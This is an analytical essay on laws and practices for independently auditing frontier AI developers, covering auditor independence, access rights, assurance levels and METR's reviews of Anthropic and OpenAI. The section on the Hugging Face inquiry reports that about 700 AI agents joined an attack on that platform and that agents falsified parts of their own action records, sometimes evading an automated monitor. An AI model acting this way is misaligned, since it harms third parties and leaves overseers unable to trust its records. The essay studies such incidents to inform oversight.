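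All this depends on the July text. The "federal floor" in Trahan's November update would normally let Illinois keep a stricter audit. Neither version is law, and the current Congress ends in less than a month.

### Supporters and opponents

OpenAI has endorsed legislation requiring outside audits of frontier developers. A large developer has practical reasons to prefer a federal version, since it would replace several sets of state rules with one. The FRONTIER Act would also let federal officials restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk only through its emergency procedure. The developer would get written reasons, a hearing and eventually a court review. Anthropic and OpenAI had no assurance of these when the government limited their models in June.

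In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further, calling for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. An evaluator inside a laboratory could see a dangerous result while a model was still in training, but a yearly auditor might read about it ten months later. An IVO would come closer to this arrangement than the Illinois audit does, because its assessment continues between reports, but the bill doesn't require the IVO's staff to work at the company.

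David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. The charge is stronger against government approval of training than against audits. If training needed approval, a newcomer might have to wait for permission to train a rival model, and established companies would probably help write the conditions. Companies that are already large would pay for the audits in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act, and only the very largest would pay for an IVO.

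Industry could still influence an audit law through its criteria. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to use "widely-accepted" practices and auditors to use "generally accepted" methods. Because the field is young, the largest laboratories invented many of those practices. If an Under Secretary copied them into the minimum requirements, each company's existing practices would become the legal standard.

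Albert raises a different danger, "audit capture", in which companies influence the auditors instead of the legislators. Under the DSA, X could replace a critical auditor with one it could expect to withhold judgement. The FRONTIER Act does not stop a developer from doing the same after an unfavourable compliance audit, although the next auditor could at least read the last report unredacted.

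## Who may audit, who pays and what counts as independent

The Digital Services Act (DSA) lets each platform choose its own auditor, so X could replace the one that had criticised it. Other AI audit laws also generally let the company choose and pay its auditor. Legislators have instead tried to protect the auditor's judgement by limiting its investments, its other work for the client, the jobs its staff may take and the terms of its fee.

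### The rules side by side

The ISO/IEC 42006 row also includes ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general certification standard it builds on. California has two rows because its laws regulate different groups of auditors.

| Regime | Financial ties | Other services | Job moves | Fees | Choice of auditor | Licence or register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | No direct or material indirect interest in the employer or vendor | No auditor who has helped develop, distribute or use the tool | No job with the employer or vendor during the audit | No rule on result-dependent fees | Employer chooses | None |
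| Digital Services Act | No conflict of interest with the platform | No related services for 12 months before and after the audit | General duty of independence | Must not depend on the result | Platform chooses, for at most 10 years in a row | None |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifier must show that financial pressure does not affect it | No consultancy on management systems | Normally a two-year wait for anyone who advised the client | Client pays; general duty of impartiality | Company chooses | Voluntary accreditation |
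| Illinois SB 315 | No financial interest in the developer | Auditor discloses conflicts | Auditor discloses staff conflicts | Must not depend on the result | Developer chooses | None |
| California SB 813 | IVO must manage conflicts | No operational or management dependence on the client | Left to the state agency | Market rates; must not depend on the result | Developer chooses whether to hire one | Voluntary state designation |
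| California AB 1405 | No interest likely to impair independence | No auditing of its own work | 12-month wait for some former staff; no job talks during the audit | Reasonable pay allowed; no express ban on result-dependent fees | Auditee chooses | Compulsory registration from 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yearly auditor discloses conflicts | Disclosed if a conflict | Disclosed if a conflict | Developer pays | Developer chooses | Licence for IVOs only |

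The DSA, the Illinois act and SB 813 all ban fees that depend on the audit's result, which is the closest thing to a common rule. The ban would stop a developer from offering an auditor $300,000 plus a $100,000 bonus for a clean report. AB 1405 doesn't mention such bonuses, but its general rule against compromising financial interests would probably cover this one. None of these rules deals with an auditor's incentive to go easy on a developer to keep its business. An auditor paid a flat $300,000 a year could lose next year's fee if its report is harsh.

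The limits on other services vary more. Under the DSA, a firm that helped a platform design its advertising labels must wait a year before auditing it, but a firm that only gives the platform tax advice can audit it straight away. A body that certifies management systems may not sell advice on them to anyone.

Waiting periods for staff differ too. New York City permanently bars anyone who helped build a hiring tool from auditing it, but a former payroll clerk at the vendor could audit the tool as soon as they left the company. Under AB 1405, an engineer who helped build the tool as the vendor's employee could join an audit firm and audit it after 12 months.

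Only the DSA requires a change of auditor, after ten years, and no platform will reach that limit until the 2030s. Rotation would have a drawback for AI audits, because a new firm would spend much of its first year learning how the developer's systems work.

### California's two laws

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) presents SB 813 and AB 1405 together, though SB 813 creates a voluntary mark of quality and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register.

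SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an IVO. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, applicants will have to describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff and are free from control by the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, for example over a conflict of interest, poor record-keeping or weak cybersecurity. The act sets no date for designating the first IVO.

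The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the systems work, and as rivals they have some reason to watch each other. But they also share an interest in criteria that all their employers can accept.

No developer has to hire an IVO, and SB 813 gives only a modest reason to do so. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A developer could show the jury a favourable audit, but the injured person's lawyer could use an unfavourable one, so a cautious developer might prefer not to be audited.

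From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to sell or conduct audits of companies' controls for complying with California law. The text on CalMatters requires auditors to list the laws they audit under, the standards they follow and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. They must keep their evidence for ten years and print their registration number on advertisements. The public will be able to report misconduct online.

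Registration is much easier to obtain than a professional licence because the act requires no exam or minimum experience. The staff on each audit must have the necessary skills between them, but the agency may have no reason to check this until someone complains.

Enforcement against unregistered firms also looks weak. The agency can remove a dishonest auditor from the register or refer it to the attorney general. Removal wouldn't deter a firm that never registered, and AB 1405 sets no fine, so the state would have to use another law.

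Accountants must register too, but AB 1405 exempts them from many of its detailed rules. A licensed accountant who follows the profession's own standards counts as meeting the law's independence requirements. The same applies to its requirements for the report's contents, as long as the report covers the required subjects. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against accountants. Relying on the profession's standards makes sense for conflicts of interest, which the profession has regulated for decades.

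However, the exemption goes too far on expertise. The requirement to have people with the right specialist skills is in the same list as the independence rules, so an accountancy firm can satisfy it by following general professional standards on competence. Those standards require accountants to turn down work they can't do, but an accountancy licence is no evidence that its holder can judge a test for biological weapons risk. The exemption also appears to cover any further professional standards the agency adopts under AB 1405.

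### How the job bans shrank

An early version of AB 1405 barred an auditor from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit. A later version also barred an auditor from auditing a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months.

The enacted law bars individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the auditee only while they are taking part in the audit. Earlier versions would have made them wait about a year after the audit before joining the auditee.

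The limit on former employees now applies only to people who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit or took a material part in it. A safety engineer who leaves the developer must wait a year before auditing its safety controls, but a salesperson can join the audit immediately after leaving.

The narrower limit is reasonable, because few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them and many of those who do have worked for a developer. Dropping the required wait between auditing a developer and working for it is harder to defend. AI developers can usually pay far more than audit firms, so an auditor who hopes to work for the client has a reason to be lenient even if nobody mentions a job during the audit. A six-month wait for senior members of the audit team would have kept most of the protection while hindering recruitment less.

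### Why earlier audit clauses disappeared

California's legislators tried several times to require audits before they settled for regulating auditors. SB 53 and the companion chatbot law, SB 243, both lost their audit clauses before they passed. SB 503, a bill on bias in health care AI that was still pending in July 2026, also lost its audit clause. So did AB 1064, which would have restricted children's access to companion chatbots and which Governor Newsom later vetoed.

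The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 cites a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups opposing AB 1405. The groups argued that an auditor's independence matters less if nobody has certified the auditor's skills or can punish misconduct. They called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it had no full set of standards and too few resources for complex work. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, what standards apply and how to hold auditors to account.

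That explains why legislators passed these two laws first, but it is probably not the only reason the clauses disappeared. The committee inferred the cause from one lobbying letter, and trade groups have an interest in avoiding audits whether or not good auditors exist. TechNet also opposed SB 813's proposal to create some of the missing standards, warning of conflicts with similar schemes in Ohio and Connecticut. The Chamber objected that the bill's proposed seven-member commission could not have enough expertise to set standards for every industry. Legislators dropped the commission and the safety standards it would have written.

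The supporters had interests as well. Eticas, which sells audits of algorithms, backed SB 813 and would benefit from a larger market.

*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), a column republished for accountants, argues that the Illinois act depends on a profession that doesn't exist. This is still partly right, because Illinois needs auditors from January 2028, a year before California's register becomes compulsory. However, firms rarely train staff for work that no customer has to buy, so a legislature that waits for the profession to mature before requiring audits could wait a long time. Setting a date some 18 months ahead, as Illinois did, is more likely to produce auditors.

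### The auditee's money

Defenders of making companies pay for their own audits usually argue that the companies create the risk and can afford the bill. This arrangement also spares taxpayers the expense and lets a company hire an auditor without waiting for a government budget. The auditor has a reputation to protect, since it may lose other clients if it approves a dangerous developer.

Reputation protects the public only if people eventually discover which audits were bad. A restaurant inspector who misses a filthy kitchen may hear about food poisoning within a week. But if an auditor overlooks a weakness that has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, there is about a 90% chance that it won't cause one for a decade. In the meantime, lenient auditors could win more business than strict ones.

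Evidence from pollution audits suggests that it matters a great deal who chooses and pays the auditor. In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published a two-year experiment from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution.

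Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the central fund alone. The repeat measurements may have been vital, and they are easier to make on a chimney than on a developer's safety procedures. Still, the experiment gives lawmakers good reason to doubt that a ban on result-dependent fees is enough.

### Other ways to choose and pay

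Developers could pay into a common fund that hires the auditors. Anthropic's policy proposals of June 2026, quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, include government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. An auditor paid this way would not lose its income by criticising one contributor, if the fund also chose the auditor. If each developer could still pick its own, an auditor known for harsh reports would get little work, even if the fund paid. A fund would also do little about a bad practice that every contributor shared.

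A regulator could assign the auditor instead, as the European Commission does for some biometric systems. The company would still pay, but it couldn't choose a lenient auditor. However, officials might choose poorly or for political reasons. The company would also need some way to object, for instance if the auditor had close ties to a competitor.

An insurer that covers a developer against claims would want an accurate audit before setting the price, because a lenient auditor would cost it money. This should work fairly well for common, moderate losses such as data breaches. It works badly for catastrophes, because the policy caps the insurer's loss. If a policy pays at most $200 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $1 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one. Insurers also have almost no past catastrophes from which to estimate a price.

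Governments could let companies keep paying their own auditors but check the auditors more closely. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can fine them. Under AB 1405, California's agency may investigate when it receives a complaint, but the auditor and the client are best placed to notice a careless audit, and the auditor is unlikely to complain while the client may be happy with it. AB 1405 also protects an auditor's employees from retaliation if they report misconduct, but regular inspections would be more reliable. An inspector could repeat part of the work on a few audits a year, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

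Having a regulator assign auditors and fund the audits through a levy on developers looks like the best arrangement for the few companies that build frontier models. It would be excessive for every employer that uses a hiring tool, and inspecting a sample of those employers' audits would cost far less.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

An inquiry at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows how much a company can control an outside investigation even when it pays no fee. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several AI models when about 700 agents, meaning separate copies of models working on tasks, joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*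 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found over six days at OpenAI's premises and the terms on which they worked.

METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. The investigators needed the credits to analyse roughly 1,300 records of agents' actions, many of them millions of words long.

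The credits were useful only for the inquiry, so they gave METR much less reason to please OpenAI than $400,000 in cash would have. Such an inquiry would cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue 0.08% of that revenue, so the companies that Illinois will audit seem able to afford it, though Semafor treats the bill as a sign that overseeing AI may be too expensive. The cost is a bigger problem for a non-profit, which might be unable to do the work unless the company supplied the credits.

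OpenAI's other powers mattered more. It set the dates the inquiry covered, and the parties agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix the problem were outside the scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators were free to describe the general terms of the arrangement. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

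The investigators also disclosed that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its staff worried a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this affected some decisions during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings.

These terms were better than those of an earlier review. In October, METR (2025) published its assessment of how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could make one of its openly available models more dangerous. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to give OpenAI the text for review and approval. In 2026, METR at least had the right to describe its terms of engagement.

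The inquiry was not an audit, because METR didn't judge OpenAI against stated criteria, and AB 1405's rules would not have applied to it. But METR could have passed the usual tests of independence, since it took no payment and so had no fee that depended on the result. Those tests would not have shown that OpenAI decided whether the inquiry happened, approved its scope and could redact the report. Anthropic's June proposals come closer to addressing this, because evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish what they liked, including criticism of the developer's conduct during the review.

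The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) raises the further problem that METR analysed the incident with a model from the same family as GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in it. In a separate summary of the inquiry, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an unreleased OpenAI model.

An AI system used to check closely related models might miss problems because it shares their weaknesses. METR found several cases where its automated search had missed agents tampering with their records. The investigators attribute these misses mostly to the complexity of the tampering, and nobody has tested whether another company's model would have done better.

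### Grading independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence on three scales, each from 0 to 3, to make such problems visible. The proposal is for audits of AI agents and audits in which agents do some of the checking.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What AI the auditor shares with the auditee | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditee, which reviews itself | Same model, tools and hosting | The audited agent, whose own account is the evidence |
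| 1 | The auditee, through a second team in the same reporting line | A different version of the model, or the same tools or hosting | The company that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and set of tools | Nobody after the record is sealed, though the company could invent it beforehand |
| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared trained component | Only someone who can break the secure hardware that produces the record |

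The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. An audit would get grade 0 if the auditor relied on the auditee's own model, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. If a company won't disclose which AI it uses, the second score can't exceed 1.

On these scales, METR's inquiry would score at most 2 for control because it had no enforceable right of access. The AI part of its analysis would score 0 or 1 because METR used an OpenAI model. The evidence would score at most 1, since OpenAI supplied the records and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. The $400,000 in credits was therefore not the inquiry's weakest point.

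Shared AI matters because reviewers that make the same mistakes add little to each other. Ghanem and Al-Bander measure this with a formula from survey statistics:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of reviewers, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their mistakes. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same faults. The result, n_eff, is the number of fully independent reviewers whose average opinion would be equally reliable. For nine AI reviewers with a correlation of 0.5:

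n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 9 / 5 = 1.8

Nine reviewers therefore count as fewer than two independent ones, and at this correlation adding more can never raise that number above two. A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for AI. In one experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, nine language models from seven families judged written answers and were worth only about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. But auditing is a different task, so that correlation may not carry over.

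The formula measures how reliable the reviewers' average opinion is, not how many faults get past all of them. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faults and the correlation is 0.44. If every model of that kind misses some of the same faults, as many as 4.6% of faults could get past all nine reviewers. If the faults only vary in difficulty, just 0.9% might. The correlation is the same in both cases, so an auditor would need to test groups of at least three reviewers to tell them apart.

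The same paper estimates how well different kinds of audit would work, using a mathematical model with assumed values rather than data from real audits. In the model, an internal team that uses the auditee's kind of AI and ordinary logs catches and reports 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. That figure assumes that 90% of the AI reviewer's misses have the same cause as the auditee's and that the team reports 60% of what it finds. Varying these two assumptions within the range the paper considers plausible gives results from 2.0% to 15.7%.

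In the most surprising result, an outside firm that uses the same kind of AI as the company it audits finds and reports 8.9% of faults of the type it handles worst. For an internal team that uses different AI and tamper-proof records, the figure is 51.6%. This suggests that a company might gain more by changing its auditor's tools than by hiring an outside firm.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the internal team reports 60% of its findings. If managers pressed the team so hard that it reported only 10%, its result would fall to about 8.6%, slightly below the outside firm's. Lawmakers have good reason to start with who controls the auditor, because pressure from managers is the problem that law can most easily reduce.

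Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that New York City's definition of an independent auditor and ISO/IEC 42006's impartiality rules deal only with control. AB 1405's independence rules likewise cover interests, relationships and past work but not shared models. California's agency could fill part of this gap without new legislation. SB 813 already requires would-be IVOs to describe the technologies they propose to use, so the agency could use the application form to ask which AI models they rely on and who made them.

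## What auditors may see and how much assurance they can give

Even an independent auditor can judge only what it is allowed to see. A bias audit in New York requires only a table of applicants and outcomes. An auditor checking a frontier developer's safety measures needs far more information, much of it confidential.

### Kinds of access

The table runs roughly from the shallowest access to the deepest.

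| What the auditor sees | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Public information, such as safety frameworks | The developer published a report when it released the model | Staff ran the tests that the report describes |
| Answers to the auditor's own queries | The product explains how to make a certain poison when someone asks in a certain way | No other wording would get the same answer |
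| The model's internals, including its weights | The model knows the recipe even though the product refuses to give it | Managers considered this danger before release |
| Training records | The logged training runs used 8 × 10^25 operations | The developer did no training outside the logs |
| Internal documents | The safety chief signed the release form on 3 March | The safety chief felt free to refuse |
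| Staff interviews | Engineers know whom to call when a safeguard fails | Nobody copied the weights last year |
| System logs | An employee's account copied the weights on 4 May | Nobody copied them from a server that keeps no logs |

Auditors have "black-box" access to a model if they can only send it queries and read the answers. With "white-box" access they can inspect everything inside it, and "grey-box" access lies in between.

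*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says an auditor may also need to test the model without its safeguards. Safeguards can fail, so the worst case depends on what the model can do without them. An auditor who tests only the finished product can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or a filter is hiding it.

An auditor with deep access to one model can still be misled about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a correct finding about one part of a company that gives a wrong picture of the whole. For example, an auditor might correctly find a public chatbot safe while the developer's staff use a stronger unreleased model with fewer safeguards.

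Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors "need access to people, primarily" (quoted in Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). He argues that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. An engineer can tell the auditor which five documents matter and which procedure everyone ignores.

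### What the law guarantees

The table compares auditors' legal rights. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and its independent verification organisation (IVO) would assess the largest developers.

| Audit | What the auditor may see | Limits on access | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | "Reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes under the act | Developer may require on-site review and confidentiality, and restrict note-taking and copying | No separate penalty |
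| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The same, plus records, staff and systems | As in Illinois | Fine of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems | Reasonable rules, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information | Fine of up to $1 million a day; the IVO must describe the gap in its report |
| EU Digital Services Act | All relevant data and premises, and answers to questions | Auditor must protect confidential information, but this must not hamper the audit | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover; the auditor must explain what it could not examine |
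| EU AI Act, notified body | Technical file, training and test data; model parameters only as a last resort | Security safeguards | No certificate |

The Illinois General Assembly's act gives auditors a right to "materials", a word that fits documents better than people. A developer could hand over its written procedure for approving releases but refuse to let the auditor interview the manager who applies it. The auditor could reply that it can't assess internal controls without that interview, but the act doesn't settle whether the developer must allow it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026) avoids the problem by naming personnel and systems.

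A notified body starts with the provider's written account of the system before it sees any raw data, while an auditor under the Digital Services Act can choose its own questions from the start.

Illinois's penalty clause covers a developer that fails to have an audit, but doesn't mention one that has an audit and withholds evidence. The attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary evidence doesn't meet the act's requirement. If a court agreed, the fine for a first violation would be at most $1 million, while the fine under the federal bill could reach $1 million a day.

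An auditor can also respond in its report when a company refuses to share information. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company withholds information without good reason, citing accounting standards as a precedent. But accountants who can't get enough evidence usually only qualify their opinion or decline to give one, which warns investors without accusing the company of anything. When X failed to produce a risk assessment it said it had, FTI went further and counted the failure against the company.

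An auditor in Illinois must describe the information it reviewed, but it doesn't have to list what it requested and never received, so readers could easily miss a refusal to provide information.

State officials may not be able to fill the gap, because no state body in Illinois has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report (DLA Piper, 2026). Under the federal bill, officials could read an IVO's unredacted report and the evidence behind it. The bill contradicts itself on the yearly audit. One clause gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a redacted copy, and another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

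### Four levels of assurance

The Illinois act also doesn't specify how thorough an audit must be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence readers should place in an audit of a frontier developer.

| | Level 1: limited | Level 2: moderate | Level 3: high | Level 4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
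| Access to models | Queries to several versions, with some safeguards on or off | Partial access to internals; samples of training logs; computing records | Full access to all models and training data | The same, plus tamper-evident records and hardware checks |
| Access to the company | Organisation chart, written statements, a few interviews | Safety and security documents, decision records, interviews across departments | Any system, process or decision, and all relevant staff | The same for several separate teams, plus inspections at short notice |
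| Reliance on company statements | Heavy | Statements guide the work, but conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence | Low; auditors verify every important claim | Auditors assume that the company may try to cheat |
| Scope | One system | One or more systems and wider company practices | The whole company | The whole company, including its hardware |
| Can it rule out deception? | No | No, though it can catch carelessness and selective reporting | Most kinds, but not the most sophisticated | Yes, apart from methods unknown to the auditors |
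| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest practical change is between levels 1 and 2. At level 1, an auditor might report that in three weeks it found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor would rerun some of the developer's tests to see whether it gets the same results. It would also check that the model it examined is the one customers use, and compare release records with what staff say happened.

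At level 3, auditors would track how the developer uses its computing power. If its chips could have performed 5 × 10^26 operations in a quarter and the records show only 3 × 10^26, the auditor would ask what happened to the rest. The chips may have been idle, or the developer may have trained a model it didn't disclose.

Level 3 also requires that someone other than the auditee pay for the audit and that an oversight body receive unredacted reports. An Illinois audit in which the developer pays and the state sees only a redacted report could not reach level 3, however much the developer showed its auditor.

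Level 4 draws on arms control. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need this level of assurance to check each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement.

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to become practical in the first half of the year. They considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible with current technology, but thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Some of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits. But they also acknowledge that a level 1 audit proves little, which is unlikely to increase that demand.

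The estimated cost of a level 2 audit is about the same as the Illinois act's highest fine for a first violation, or higher, so a developer that cared only about money could skip the audit and be no worse off that year. A second violation could cost it $3 million, and the publicity might cost more.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that its security would stop criminals from stealing its model weights. A thief with the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, so many other safety claims depend on this one.

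At level 1, the auditor reads the security policy, finds out who is responsible for it and gets a written statement from the head of security. The auditor could then report that the policy has no obvious gaps. Testing the company's public chatbot would add little, because a company can protect its chatbot well and still leave its training servers exposed. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

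At level 2, the auditor compares a sample of access records with the list of people who need the weights. It might find that 12 former contractors still have working accounts. It could also hire specialists to try to break in, and report that the defences held on the servers they attacked. The auditor would probably miss a copy of the weights on a server the developer hadn't listed.

At level 3, the auditor could examine every server and watch for changes over several years. It would be much more likely to find the unlisted copy, but it would still assume that its monitoring tools work. An attacker who had tampered with those tools, or with the chips before delivery, could escape notice.

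At level 4, inspectors could arrive at short notice, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who reveal a theft. They would have a good chance of exposing managers who were covering one up, but they couldn't rule out a method of attack that nobody had thought of.

No audit could support a claim that theft is impossible. A claim that an auditor can check would specify which servers and which attackers it covers, since defences that stop a criminal gang may not stop an intelligence service.

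### What outside assessors received in 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, according to Brundage and colleagues. System cards for new models sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them or explaining their methods, so readers couldn't ask the evaluators what they had seen.

METR had better access than most. In October 2025, Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage people's work. METR asked for more evidence and received it in writing and in conversation. It concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits.

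METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. This included the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Customers usually can't see this text in full, and the public can't use internal models.

METR has still criticised a company that gave it better access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Anthropic's February 2026 report on the danger of AI automating research. Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, but METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low.

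Anthropic went further in October 2026, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access like that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can redact non-public information.

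Krywko quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, who calls working this closely with a company "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Evaluators who eat lunch with the safety team every day may come to share its assumptions or hesitate to embarrass people they like.

The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

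METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, shows why unredacted access matters. According to Anthropic's public report in August, AI had sped up its research substantially, though by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

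A reader of the public report could not have known how close the figure was. Nothing in the public sentence was false, so an auditor who checked only for false statements would have had little to report.

The October arrangement comes close to level 2 in depth, but the assessment covered one question and appeared three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access. A level 2 audit would take months and also look at security, governance and several other risks. Anthropic granted the access voluntarily, whereas an auditor in Illinois will have a legal right to evidence, though the developer may limit that evidence to what the audit reasonably requires.

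### Companies' objections

Companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets. An audit firm may work for several rivals, and an auditor can't forget one developer's training method when auditing the next. Anthropic also points out that some of its safety information could help malicious actors.

Other industries have ways to share secrets safely. When one company considers buying another, it may use a "clean team", whose members read the other firm's confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about the most sensitive unreleased models, which they refer to by codenames. Contracts can also make an auditor liable for a leak.

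Another objection is that the weights become easier to steal as more people get access to them. However, an auditor rarely needs its own copy. It can work on a monitored computer at the developer's offices, or send tests to a secure environment that returns only the results. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried the second approach with the software group OpenMined, but only on small models not in commercial use. The environment should also hide the tests from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model to pass them.

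Some of these protections make the audit harder to check. If an Illinois developer bans its auditor from keeping any material, nobody can later repeat the work from the auditor's files. An IVO under the federal bill would have to keep its supporting evidence for at least five years. Illinois could allow a compromise in which the developer stores the evidence under seal and the auditor keeps a digital fingerprint of each file to reveal any later change.

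Legal privilege is a harder problem. A company's communications with its lawyers are normally confidential, but in American courts a company that shows them to an outside auditor may lose that protection, and someone suing over an accident could then demand to see them. The auditor can usually work from the underlying facts instead, such as logs and test results, which don't become privileged just because a lawyer has read them. If they did, a developer could hide its worst incidents by asking its lawyers to investigate them.

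Companies also fear that audits will delay releases. A month-long audit before each release could be expensive in a competitive market, but neither the Illinois act nor the federal bill makes a developer wait for an audit before releasing a model. Developers can also delay auditors. If a developer takes six weeks to produce each document, the auditor may have to finish its report without them. The federal bill requires "timely" access, but the Illinois act does not. Brundage and colleagues propose that an independent mediator quickly settle disputes over access.

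Redacted public versions are the usual answer to several of these objections, because they let the auditor see everything relevant without publishing anything unsafe. But the company generally decides what is safe to publish. Krywko reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has promised not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety", and Edwards expects redactions to be political and commercial decisions.

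Chiodo's position is too strict, since a full report on how to steal a model's weights would help thieves. But the November redactions show how much a company can remove without breaking a promise like Amodei's. The federal bill has a better solution for IVO reports. An official who thinks a redaction is too broad could ask the Under Secretary to review it. The Under Secretary could read the original in private and would have to decide within 30 days. Illinois has no such procedure, so a reader there will have to rely on the developer's explanation of what it removed.

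## What an audit must verify and why the criteria are missing

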